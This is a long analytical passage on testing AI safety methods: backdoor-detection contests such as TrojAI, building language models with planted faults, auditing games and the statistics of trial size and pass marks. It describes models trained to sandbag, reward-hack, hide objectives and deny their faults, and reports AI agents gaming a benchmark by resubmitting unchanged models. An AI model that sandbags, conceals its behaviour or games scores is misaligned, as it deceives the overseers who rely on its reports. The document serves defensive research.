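This measure penalises overconfidence heavily. If a detector is certain that a clean model has a backdoor, *p* is 0 and the penalty is infinite. Teams soon learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and they spent a lot of time adjusting them in other ways. Some of these adjustments improved their scores without helping them find more backdoors.

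The programme later switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an ROC-AUC of 1. An adopter also needs to know the score at which to reject a model, which ROC-AUC does not provide. A new testbed could report both ROC-AUC and the false-alarm rate at a threshold that the entrant fixes in advance.

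### Whether teams fitted their detectors to the hidden models

When the first round ended, NIST ran the holdout set on every container that had passed on the test set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the results for five containers from four teams. Two from IceTorch had cross-entropies of 0.225 and 0.233, and one from Perspecta had 0.281, all comfortably better than the pass mark. The other two, from trojaicy and Cassandra-XF, scored 0.399 and 0.414 and would have failed.

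NIST took this as good news, since some teams had passed again and the field as a whole had not overfitted the test set. But two of the four teams that had passed on the leaderboard failed on fresh models. This might have been bad luck, since they missed the target by 0.05 and 0.07, and the 95% confidence intervals NIST reported for their scores were about 0.12. Without a holdout set, though, nobody would have had a reason to doubt any of the four teams' results.

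The testers returned to the question with the image round of February 2021, which had 288 models in each hidden set. They ran the submissions on the training set and both hidden sets, and plotted three teams' results over time. A team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers began with a poor detector. Its next three detectors did very well on the training models and badly on both hidden sets, a clear sign of overfitting to the public data. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the round.

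None of the three teams did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they apparently had not learned the hidden answers from repeated scores. Three teams in one round are weak evidence, but the result suggests that a limit on submissions and a few hundred hidden models can be enough to prevent this.

Testers build the holdout set in the same way as the test set, so it can't show whether a detector will work on models built differently. Reese and colleagues therefore also took three image rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each round's detectors on the other rounds' models. Although all three rounds involved the same task, the best detectors from August did only slightly better than the rest on December's models, if at all, and generally did poorly on February's. A December detector from Arm and the University of California, San Diego, did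 well on its own round and badly on the other two.

By February, the Perspecta team had detectors that worked well on the models from the February and August rounds, and passably on those from December. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the team had already worked on the two earlier rounds. NIST had also announced that it would publish the first round's hidden models once the round was over, and if it did the same after later rounds, the team could have practised on them. It is fairer to test a detector on models that came later, and the results of those tests were poor.

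NIST's *Results* page, which explains the leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to the specific models in a round and do not indicate a detector's general quality. An adopter who looked only at the rankings could easily miss this warning.

### Which detectors worked

Teams converged on two approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. A team calculates features such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer, then trains a classifier on models known to be clean or faulty. *Trigger inversion* searches for a small change to the input that reliably makes the model give a wrong answer, which may be the trigger.

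Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. It produced acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds. The table compares ICSI's weight analysis with the best reported trigger-inversion result, which came from Purdue in the first row and SRI in the others.

| Round | Weight analysis (ROC-AUC) | Trigger inversion (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|
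| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, early 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The word "arguably" is warranted because trigger inversion had a large lead in only one of these rounds, and neither approach did well on network traffic. The choice of team could matter more than the choice of approach. In the image round of February 2021, three groups used trigger inversion. SRI scored 0.93 and Purdue 0.90, but Indiana University scored only 0.61. An adopter therefore needs results for a particular piece of software, since results for trigger inversion in general would be of little use.

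Weight analysis is usually fast, but somebody has to build a library of clean and faulty models to train the classifier. It became less accurate on larger models, where many tiny changes to the weights can add up to a backdoor. It also gives the user only a probability that the model has a backdoor. Trigger inversion needs far more computing power and works best when the trigger is small and consistent, but it can produce the trigger itself, which a buyer could show to the supplier.

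Neither approach transferred easily from one kind of model to another. A detector for image models usually could not run on language models, and teams needed substantial work to adapt the same idea to a new domain. The variety of approaches may still have been useful. When the testers combined detectors from several teams, the combinations beat those built from one team's detectors, although results on holdout models varied. Only an operator that holds every team's software can easily test such combinations.

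The testers also studied which properties of a model made its backdoor hard to detect. In the object-detection round of August 2022, they examined 70 good detectors from ten teams. These were right about 94% of models trained on fewer than four passes through their data, but only 75% of models trained for longer. Other patterns were inconsistent between rounds. Backdoors were harder to detect in less accurate models in the image round of February 2021, but in more accurate models in that of September 2022.

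Some of these patterns may be due to chance, because the testers had only about 300 models to analyse from the February 2021 round. By their count, the settings they could vary in that round allowed about 900 million different models.

### Faults that nobody planted

Detectors look for misbehaviour, but models misbehave for many reasons besides trojans. Some misclassify a category because they were poorly trained. Almost any image model will also make a mistake on an input designed to fool it, and such an input can look very much like a trigger. These false alarms were a problem throughout the programme. The testers tried to limit them by making their models as accurate as possible and harder to fool, and the teams added filters to their detectors.

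These precautions made the tests fairer, but probably also easier than real use. The testers discarded some of their own models for being too inaccurate to test, which a buyer cannot do with a supplier's model. The even split between clean and faulty models probably also made the task easier. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In an evenly split test set, nine in ten of its alarms are correct, but if only one model in 100 is faulty, about one in 12 is correct.

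"Natural" trojans are a harder problem. A model may learn a misleading shortcut from its training data, for example that cows appear on grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit the shortcut like a backdoor. A detector that flags such a model loses points because the answer key lists the model as clean, though a buyer would probably want the warning. Reese and colleagues claim at one point to have overcome these false alarms, but they also list them as a subject for future research, so the problem is probably unsolved.

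An operator should decide before a round how to treat faults that nobody planted. One option is to have a person examine every alarm on a supposedly clean model, then report confirmed weaknesses separately from false alarms. This would take time, but detectors would not be penalised for finding real weaknesses.

### Removing backdoors

By the second phase, IARPA also wanted methods that could repair a model, since throwing away an expensive one is often impractical. The testers scored repairs by *fidelity*, which multiplies the share of the trigger's success rate that the repair eliminates by the share of the model's normal accuracy that it preserves. For example, a repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and preserves 90% of the model's accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

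Some methods did well on image models. SRI trained a network to correct a model's internal activity as it ran, using 300 ordinary images for reference, and reported a fidelity of at least 0.94. Simply deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52.

Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best of seven entries had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66% of the time on the models it had treated. An entry that may have been NIST's sample code (it had the same name) came third, ahead of four research entries.

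Reese and colleagues conclude that complete trojan removal is still an unsolved problem. Even after a good repair, a defender cannot be sure that nothing is left. A repair also usually makes the model less capable, and if the model was clean to begin with, that loss brings no benefit. Adopters should therefore use other safeguards even when a repair has a high fidelity score.

### Outside teams and eventual users

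Anyone with an institutional contact could enter the leaderboard, and IARPA hoped to attract researchers from around the world. Reese and colleagues admit that fewer took part than they had wanted. Outside teams had to do the same packaging and debugging as the contracted teams, but without contract funding, which may have put many off. A testbed that depends on outside entrants might need to offer small grants or lend them an engineer, as the hurricane testbed did with its programmer.

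The published models seem to have attracted more interest than the competition. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Reese says that the research and testing teams produced just over 150 publications and that much of the data has become a standard for research on such attacks. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which was not part of the programme, used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents. Reese was describing his own programme, so his account may be favourable, but an operator can get this benefit with fairly little effort by releasing hidden models once it has finished with them.

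Adoption was still only a hope when the research teams finished their work. Reese told SIGNAL Media that some teams might start companies, though he could not say for certain. He also wanted an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, named after the American company that certifies the safety of electrical goods, so that the government could check models before buying them. By contrast, the forecast centre's director in Miami had to accept, defer or reject each method. Under a similar arrangement for TrojAI, an agency might have run the best detectors on models it was about to buy, then reported how many alarms they raised and how it responded.

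### The late move to language models

TrojAI included large language models only in its last year of rounds. The testers needed models whose weights they could download and alter, and these were scarce until Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. The three language-model rounds contain 194 of the programme's 19,264 models, about 1%, but take up a quarter of the storage.

Four teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 in the April 2024 round, yet Reese and colleagues describe language models as an unsolved problem that makes traditional detection methods obsolete. A follow-up test helps explain this apparent conflict. To qualify for the round, a faulty model had to respond to its triggers more than 95% of the time. The testers ran the four teams' detectors on 12 leftover models whose triggers worked less reliably. Performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing.

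Detection held up much better in the same experiment on smaller question-answering models, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. Weak backdoors are therefore not always hard to find, and a dozen language models are too few to show how hard they are to find in language models. Weak backdoors still matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times does not need it to work every time. A testbed should include backdoors of different strengths from the start and report the results for each.

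The largest model in TrojAI had nine billion parameters, and the programme did not test detectors on advanced reasoning models or on AI agents built from language models. Its blind testing methods would need little change to cover these systems, but its way of supplying test models would need more, because Reese and colleagues found that good clean and faulty models became harder to produce as the models grew.

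## Building test models with known faults

Researchers call language models built with known faults "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The testbed's operator chooses a fault, trains it into an ordinary model and checks that it appears. The operator also makes similar models without the fault, hides which models have it, and replaces the set once people find out.

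### From an ordinary model to a faulty one

The fault should be one that would worry adopters. It should also appear only some of the time, or anyone could find it by chatting with the model. *AuditBench* covers 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others are rarer, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The operator also has to describe each fault precisely enough to judge whether an entrant has found it.

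*AuditBench* planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in two ways. One was to fine-tune the model (train it further) on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. The other was to use 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that had revealed the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, which a model competently hiding something would not do. *AuditBench* therefore trained them not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised the original confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions make 56 models.

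To confirm the faults, the researchers put each model through 50 scenarios and had another language model score the answers. All 56 showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did, but the difference could be slight. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) set a standard in advance for how clearly a fault had to appear, and only seven of the 13 smaller *AuditBench* models they screened met it. A tool that found nothing in the other six might have been right, since those models did not clearly show their faults.

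A model that deliberately underperforms, or *sandbags*, looks the same as one that can't do the task, so its builders need a way to prove that it can. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this with a password that restores a faulty model's full performance. Each faulty model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one task.

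Planting a fault can damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends checking that a test model keeps its general knowledge and chat quality, that its written reasoning and internal activity still resemble the original's, and that the fault disappears when its trigger is absent. The paper reviews 11 earlier projects. All of them had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four had clearly reported tests of knowledge, and none had fully reported chat quality.

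### Clean partners, secrecy and retirement

Clean models need fine-tuning too, because otherwise a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising which models were fine-tuned. Kane and colleagues made five matched pairs from one original model. In one pair, the faulty model stops warning users about obvious dangers when told in its instructions that nobody reviews its answers, while its clean partner always warns them. They then tried ten known techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour. None separated the faulty models from the clean ones, so the pairs were well matched, at least for methods that rely on questioning.

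Taylor and colleagues went further and gave some clean models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. One faulty model had such a habit too, so the habit alone did not show whether a model was faulty. No clean model was allowed to score more than five points below its original on any task in the test, but fine-tuning lowered two clean models' scores on a computer-security task by about ten points, and the builders had to leave that task out for both.

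A referee enforced the rules. The searchers promised not to compare the suspect models with one another or try to work out which original each one came from, and to disclose anything they learned by accident. An easier practice round let everyone check for leaks before the real one. A testbed could replace some of these promises by running entrants' software on its own machines, as NIST did in TrojAI.

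People who have learned a model's faults can't be tested on it again. The operator can then publish the model for others to practise on, but should not use it for scored tests. *AuditBench* released everything at once, which suits a public benchmark. It had also refined its tools on 12 of the 56 models, including the one behind a showcase result in which a tool raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. If the searcher is a language model, it may also have seen published answers during training.

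### What happened when people and AI agents searched

In an *auditing game*, people search a model for a fault without knowing what the builders planted. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a single model. The builders had given it a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in ways its developers did not intend, and had trained it to conceal this. Four teams searched the model with a range of auditing tools, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench*. This is encouraging, but the game tested only one fault. It also included no models without a planted fault, so it could not measure how often teams would report a fault that was not there.

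Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AISI, the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic, added clean models to their game. A team of three or four people built two sandbagging models and three clean ones, and tried to make them hard to tell apart. A second team of the same size had to tell which were sandbagging. This team had the weights and could inspect the models' internal activity, but could not train the models in the first phase.

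After 160 person-hours, the searchers had classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three clean models was sandbagging, and they reported that the only model fit for deployment was Cedar, which was faulty. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. They then identified Cedar as faulty and cleared one clean model, but lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other faulty model, so their final score was two out of five.

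One team and five models are too few to estimate an error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. But if the game had included only the two faulty models, the searchers would have scored one out of two in the first phase, and their three confident false alarms would not have come to light. The builders' effort also mattered a lot. In the practice round, when they barely tried to win, reading transcripts and questioning the models mostly worked.

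Games with human searchers are slow and hard to repeat, so *AuditBench* uses an AI agent instead. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the suspect model, and the researchers give it one extra black-box or white-box tool at a time. The agent doesn't know the planted behaviour. It investigates until it has written about 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), then makes ten guesses, and one correct guess counts as success. The researchers repeat this 16 times for each model and tool.

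The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tool, which has a second language model write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. These scores measure how well a tool helps the agent find a fault that certainly exists, but they don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models are faulty and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. A testbed could fix this fairly easily by adding clean models and letting the agent answer that it found nothing.

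A tool's score also depends on the agent using it. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. In other runs, a tool's output pointed directly at the planted behaviour, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion. The tools might therefore rank differently with a more capable agent, so operators should retest old tools when they upgrade the agent.

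### Whether planted faults are easier to find

The main objection to planting faults is that they may be unrealistically easy to find. Builders usually add a fault through brief training on one narrow subject, whereas real faults emerge from long training on very broad data. A tool might detect signs of the narrow training and still miss real faults.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can leave signs of that subject in its internal activity. They fed 10,000 passages of ordinary text to a model before and after fine-tuning, and recorded its activity at the first five tokens of each. They averaged the difference between the two versions and translated it into words, which were often related to the planted subject even though the passages were not. For a model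 trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". Across 33 models, an AI agent given these clues did more than twice as well at naming the general subject of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

This shortcut requires a copy of the model from before the fault was added, which an outside auditor may not have. An operator can also make the shortcut much less useful by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that this mostly removed the traces, although in some cases the model also learned the planted behaviour less well.

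Removing one shortcut does not make a test model realistic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) built 61 small models with seven training recipes. How easily tools could read the planted behaviour depended strongly on the recipe, even after the researchers adjusted for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. The most realistic recipe, which blended the fault into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, often made the behaviour harder to read. This supports the objection fairly directly, although the models had only about a billion parameters.

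Careless planting can also make a fault harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The builders had trained some to answer only yes or no, and these models could no longer explain their decisions when an auditor asked. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 with a gentler method. The models that regained the most general ability also became the easiest to read with the logit lens, a common tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words.

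Their own 163 models, with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age, gave mixed results. Models with the race bias revealed more about it if they had kept more medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias revealed less if they had kept better chat quality. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an operator cannot correct for unrealistic models by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

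Builders can reduce the damage. Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of having the model copy examples. They also blend the faulty model's weights with the original's:

*W* = (1 − *q*) × *W*(original) + *q* × *W*(faulty)

The model is the original at *q* = 0 and fully faulty at *q* = 1. In one model with the age bias, the bias appeared in roughly three quarters of cases at both *q* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, but the model's other abilities were closer to normal at *q* = 0.8. Below *q* = 0.8, the bias began to weaken.

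They advise against mixing in chat data, because it changed the style of the models' reasoning in all six comparisons they ran. This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' advice to mix in unrelated text. Both groups may be right about their own models, since the medical ones had almost no traces to remove. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, also calls for more natural test models. The best way to build them is not yet settled, so an operator would do better to use several methods.

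### Faults that nobody planted

Another reply to the objection is to test methods on faults that arose in ordinary training, as Kane and colleagues did. Their method fine-tunes a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of its adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it quickly, while one that lacks it should have difficulty learning it. The score is the amount of the behaviour after this restricted training divided by the amount after unrestricted training.

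The method separated faulty models from clean ones in the five matched pairs and in the seven *AuditBench* models. Kane and colleagues then tried it on two released models with known natural faults. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code it had not run. With 5% of the adjustable weights free to change, Qwen scored 0.64 for false claims about code. It scored 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in it.

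This is good evidence that a method can work on both planted and natural faults, but it covers only one method and two natural faults. One weakness of the Qwen comparison is that ordinary safety training might make any model slow to learn to recommend hard drugs, whether or not it has a hidden tendency to do so. The Gemma test is more convincing because its comparison behaviours were harmless, such as answering in Greek. The best share of weights to free also varied from case to case, and an auditor would not know it in advance.

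Natural faults are hard to use in tests because nobody can be sure that a model is free of them, and a failed search is weaker evidence than a training record. These faults are also usually public by the time a testbed operator can use them. Developers could supply better examples. When a developer finds and fixes a fault, the earlier version can serve as the faulty test model, with the repaired version as a fairly close match. This would require access to proprietary models.

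Good results on planted faults have not prevented surprises. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours seen in those incidents. A testbed could likewise plant faults modelled on each serious incident.

### Whether the rankings carry over

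An adopter could still use test models that were too easy to choose between two tools, as long as the better tool scored higher. The *AuditBench* results are discouraging on this point. The table shows the average change in the agent's success rate when it could use white-box tools as well as chat.

| How the builders planted the fault | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
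| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | About zero |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

White-box tools would have looked worth using in a testbed built with only the first recipe, but not in one built with only the last. The best black-box tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but it lost its lead on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. On those models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than plain chat. Average success across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest recipe and 22.2% on the hardest.

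Nobody knows which recipe most resembles a real fault. An operator should therefore publish results for each recipe separately, and an adopter should prefer a tool that does reasonably well on every recipe to one that merely has a high average. Finding out whether rankings carry over to real faults would require ranking several tools on both planted and natural faults. Kane and colleagues tested their method on both, but did not compare it with its rivals in a realistic audit.

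### Testing repairs

Tests of safety training methods often don't need planted faults, because many ordinary models already have failures that benchmarks can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten failures that small open models already had, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented the training methods and tried them out.

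The agents could change a model's weights in any way that took about 30 minutes on one processor, but could not copy answers from a stronger model. They knew the names of the three to five benchmarks for each failure but saw none of the test questions. They did not know that one further benchmark existed. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

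(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. With two benchmarks, a method that achieved 80% on one and 20% on the other would score 40%, and one that achieved 0% on either would score zero. They also disqualified any method that clearly weakened a model's general knowledge, mathematical skill or ability to follow instructions.

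For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. For seven of them, the researchers had collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, each of whom had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports scores of 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

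The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it was partly luck. The test was also not neutral, since Anthropic staff and fellows designed it, and both the agents and the software that policed them ran on Anthropic's model.

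The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. A testbed that accepts entries from AI agents will need strict limits on submissions, and its organizers should retest the winners on new material before announcing them.

Planted faults are still useful for testing safety training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested a family of methods that train a model to behave more consistently. They used four kinds of model with planted faults, because the right answer for natural misalignment is often unknown. Such training can strengthen a bad tendency that the model already has, a risk that a test on clean models would have missed.

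### What each kind of method needs

The four main kinds of safety method need rather different test material.

| Kind of method | Test material | Right answer | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Many faulty and clean models, from several recipes | Faulty or clean | Clean models that have also had fine-tuning |
| Auditing tool | Fewer models, each with a specific hidden behaviour, plus clean ones | A written description of the behaviour | The same searcher with and without the tool |
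| Safety training | Models that measurably show a failure, natural or planted | Scores on hidden benchmarks | Checks for lost abilities and needless refusals |
| Misuse filter | Harmful and harmless requests | A label on each request | New attacks in every round |

A misuse filter blocks dangerous requests or answers, so its operator can test it without faulty models. The test requests could be modeled on those of Chen and colleagues, who disguised harmful requests with a string of text designed to confuse the model, with a role-play character or by rewording. In a later experiment on larger models, they rejected any method that made a model refuse more harmless requests. A filter needs the same check, preferably with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose.

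Requests cost much less to produce than faulty models, but they become outdated faster because attackers learn what a filter blocks. The operator of a filter test should therefore spend less on a large permanent collection of requests and more on paying skilled people to attack the filter in each round. For tests of detectors and auditing tools, most of the money would go to building and checking the models.

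## Setting the size, schedule and pass mark of a multi-year trial

Test models are expensive, so an operator has to work out how many it needs before building them. The number depends mostly on the smallest difference between two methods that the adopters care about.

### How many faulty models a comparison needs

Suppose detector A catches 90% of faulty models and detector B catches 80%. The operator doesn't know this and wants a test that will probably reveal it. It has to choose a significance level, which is the chance of declaring a difference when none exists (usually 5%), and a power, which is the chance of finding a difference that does exist (usually 80%). If each detector gets its own sample of faulty models, the number needed per detector is

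*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two detection rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Here *n* is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 196, so the operator has to build almost 400 faulty models. Smaller differences cost far more. To tell 85% from 90%, it would need about 680 per detector.

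Running both detectors on the same models is much cheaper. Each model then counts twice, which halves the total at once. There is usually a further saving because some faults are easy for both detectors and some are hard for both, and only the models on which they disagree help to separate them. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for such paired tests. It replaces the square bracket above with

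*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) − 2*ρ*√[*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)]

where *ρ* is the correlation between the detectors' successes. It is 0 if they succeed on unrelated models. For rates of 90% and 80% it can't exceed 0.67, at which point A catches everything that B catches.

| Design | Correlation (*ρ*) | Faulty models to build (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models for each detector | n/a | 392 |
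| Same models for both | 0 | 196 |
| Same models for both | 0.3 | 140 |
| Same models for both | 0.5 | 102 |
| Same models for both | 0.67 | 71 |

An operator won't know the correlation in advance, but a small practice round would give a rough estimate. In 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of questions each model had to answer by a median factor of 2.15. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) gives a more cautious example. Comparing a program that finds fractures on X-rays (95% accurate) with a radiologist (90%) would take 438 patients if both read the same images, or two groups of 435 if they don't. The figure of 438 is about what the formula gives when the correlation is zero.

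Ordinary sample-size calculators can badly underestimate how many shared questions a trial needs. Kotawala tried five tools on a comparison of 65% with 60% at a correlation of 0.3, which needs 1,028 shared questions. For three of the tools, adjusting the output for pairing in the obvious way gave 515.

The formulas also treat every test model as an independent case, which is rarely true. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, with four models for each. A tool that can't recognise one behaviour will probably fail on all four of its models. The usual correction divides the number of models by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of models per behaviour and *r* measures how alike their results are. If *r* were 0.5, the 56 models would provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. Kotawala measured a similar effect on a ranking of ten language models. With 12,032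 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small for the test to detect reliably, or six after a correction for questions on the same subject. An operator with money for 100 faulty models should therefore plant many different faults and make only a few models with each.

Running a method several times on the same model helps less. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise in a model's answers, and repetition reduces only the second. The 16 runs per model and tool in *AuditBench* give a good estimate for its 56 models but little evidence about behaviours beyond the 14 it covers.

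Very small tests are nearly useless for ranking detectors. A detector that catches 10 of 12 faulty models scores 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%, so it could be barely better than a coin toss or nearly perfect. TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round had 12 hidden models, including both faulty and clean ones.

### Twenty entrants at once

A testbed with many entrants will sometimes pass a useless one by luck. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

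1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 methods then has a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, and the chance of at least one lucky pass falls back to about 5%. But the 1.96 in the sample-size formula rises to 3.02, so a paired comparison that needed 102 faulty models needs about 194.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can weaken the evidence for a ranking. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of nine language models, which make 36 pairs. After a correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. Twenty safety methods would make 190 pairs. Many adopters only want to know whether a method is good enough, so an operator can avoid most of these comparisons by testing each method against a pass mark.

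The other remedy is to retest the winners on fresh models. A useless method passes two independent tests with probability 0.05 × 0.05, again 0.25%. This remedy also needs larger tests, because a good method with an 80% chance of passing each test passes both only 64% of the time. Retesting still seems the better choice for a programme that lasts several years, because the operator can build the second test from newer models some months later. A second pass then also shows that the first result lasted. The same arithmetic applies to a single team that makes many private submissions and publishes only the best.

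### What an alarm is worth when faults are rare

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, half that of the detector in the TrojAI example, a detector that catches 90% of faulty models is wrong in most of its alarms when faults are rare. An auditor who runs it on 1,000 models, ten of them faulty, gets about 59 alarms, of which nine, or about 15%, are correct. In general, the share of alarms that are correct, or *precision*, is

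*pD* ÷ [*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

where *p* is the share of models that are faulty, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate.

| Share of models that are faulty | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Catching more of the faulty models would hardly improve precision, the share of alarms that are correct. When 1% of models are faulty, a detector that caught all of them would have a precision of only 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise precision to 27%. ROC-AUC, TrojAI's main measure, is the same in every row of the table.

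Nobody knows, even roughly, what share of commercial models have hidden faults. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with defences against impersonation and fraud, recommends reporting precision for a plausible range of base rates instead of a single one. It also suggests running checks only at high-value decisions, where attacks are more common. An AI developer could likewise use a detector only on models that have already behaved oddly or that came from an untrusted supplier.

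### From the cost of errors to a pass mark

Medicine has a method for turning such figures into a pass mark. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) proposes that researchers decide before studying a diagnostic test how many missed cases and how many false alarms would be tolerable, given what happens to patients afterwards. Researchers often skip this step. The paper cites a survey of 126 published studies of diagnostic tests in which no more than 11% justified their sample size.

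Their example is a rule for diagnosing bacterial throat infections in children, about 35% of whom have one. Experts wanted the rule to catch at least 80 to 90% of infections, and the researchers settled on 85%, or about 30 correct antibiotic prescriptions per 100 children. Doctors were prescribing antibiotics to at least 60 of every 100 children, and the researchers wanted no more than 40, which allowed ten mistaken prescriptions among the 65 uninfected children. The rule therefore had to correctly identify about 85% of the uninfected children.

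An AI auditor could reason in the same way. Suppose it screens 1,000 models a year and expects ten to be faulty. Its staff have time to investigate 50 false alarms a year, so the false-alarm rate can be at most 50 in 990, or about 5%. If the auditor will accept missing two of the ten faulty models, the detection rate must be at least 80%.

It should then check this against the cost of each error. Let *M* be the cost of missing a fault and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Using the detector is better than using nothing if

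*pDM* > (1 − *p*)*FA*

At the pass mark, this is true if a missed fault costs more than about six times as much as a false alarm. For a fault that could cause serious harm, it surely does. But if a missed fault is extremely costly, the auditor should skip the detector and investigate every model thoroughly. That becomes the better choice when

*p*(1 − *D*)*M* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)*A*

or when a missed fault costs more than about 470 times as much as a false alarm. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* uses an equivalent formula and finds that a blood test for cancer had practically no chance of being useful for patients with suspected lung cancer. Cancer was common in that group and missing it was very harmful, so referring everyone was better.

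This upper limit assumes that a thorough investigation gives the right answer. In medicine it usually does, but an AI auditor may have no reliable test, as Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game showed.

Adopters will also disagree about how serious each kind of error is. A developer bears the delay when a detector wrongly flags its model, while much of the harm from a missed fault would fall on other people. It would be sensible for an operator to publish both error rates with their confidence intervals, so that an adopter that weighs the errors differently can apply its own pass mark.

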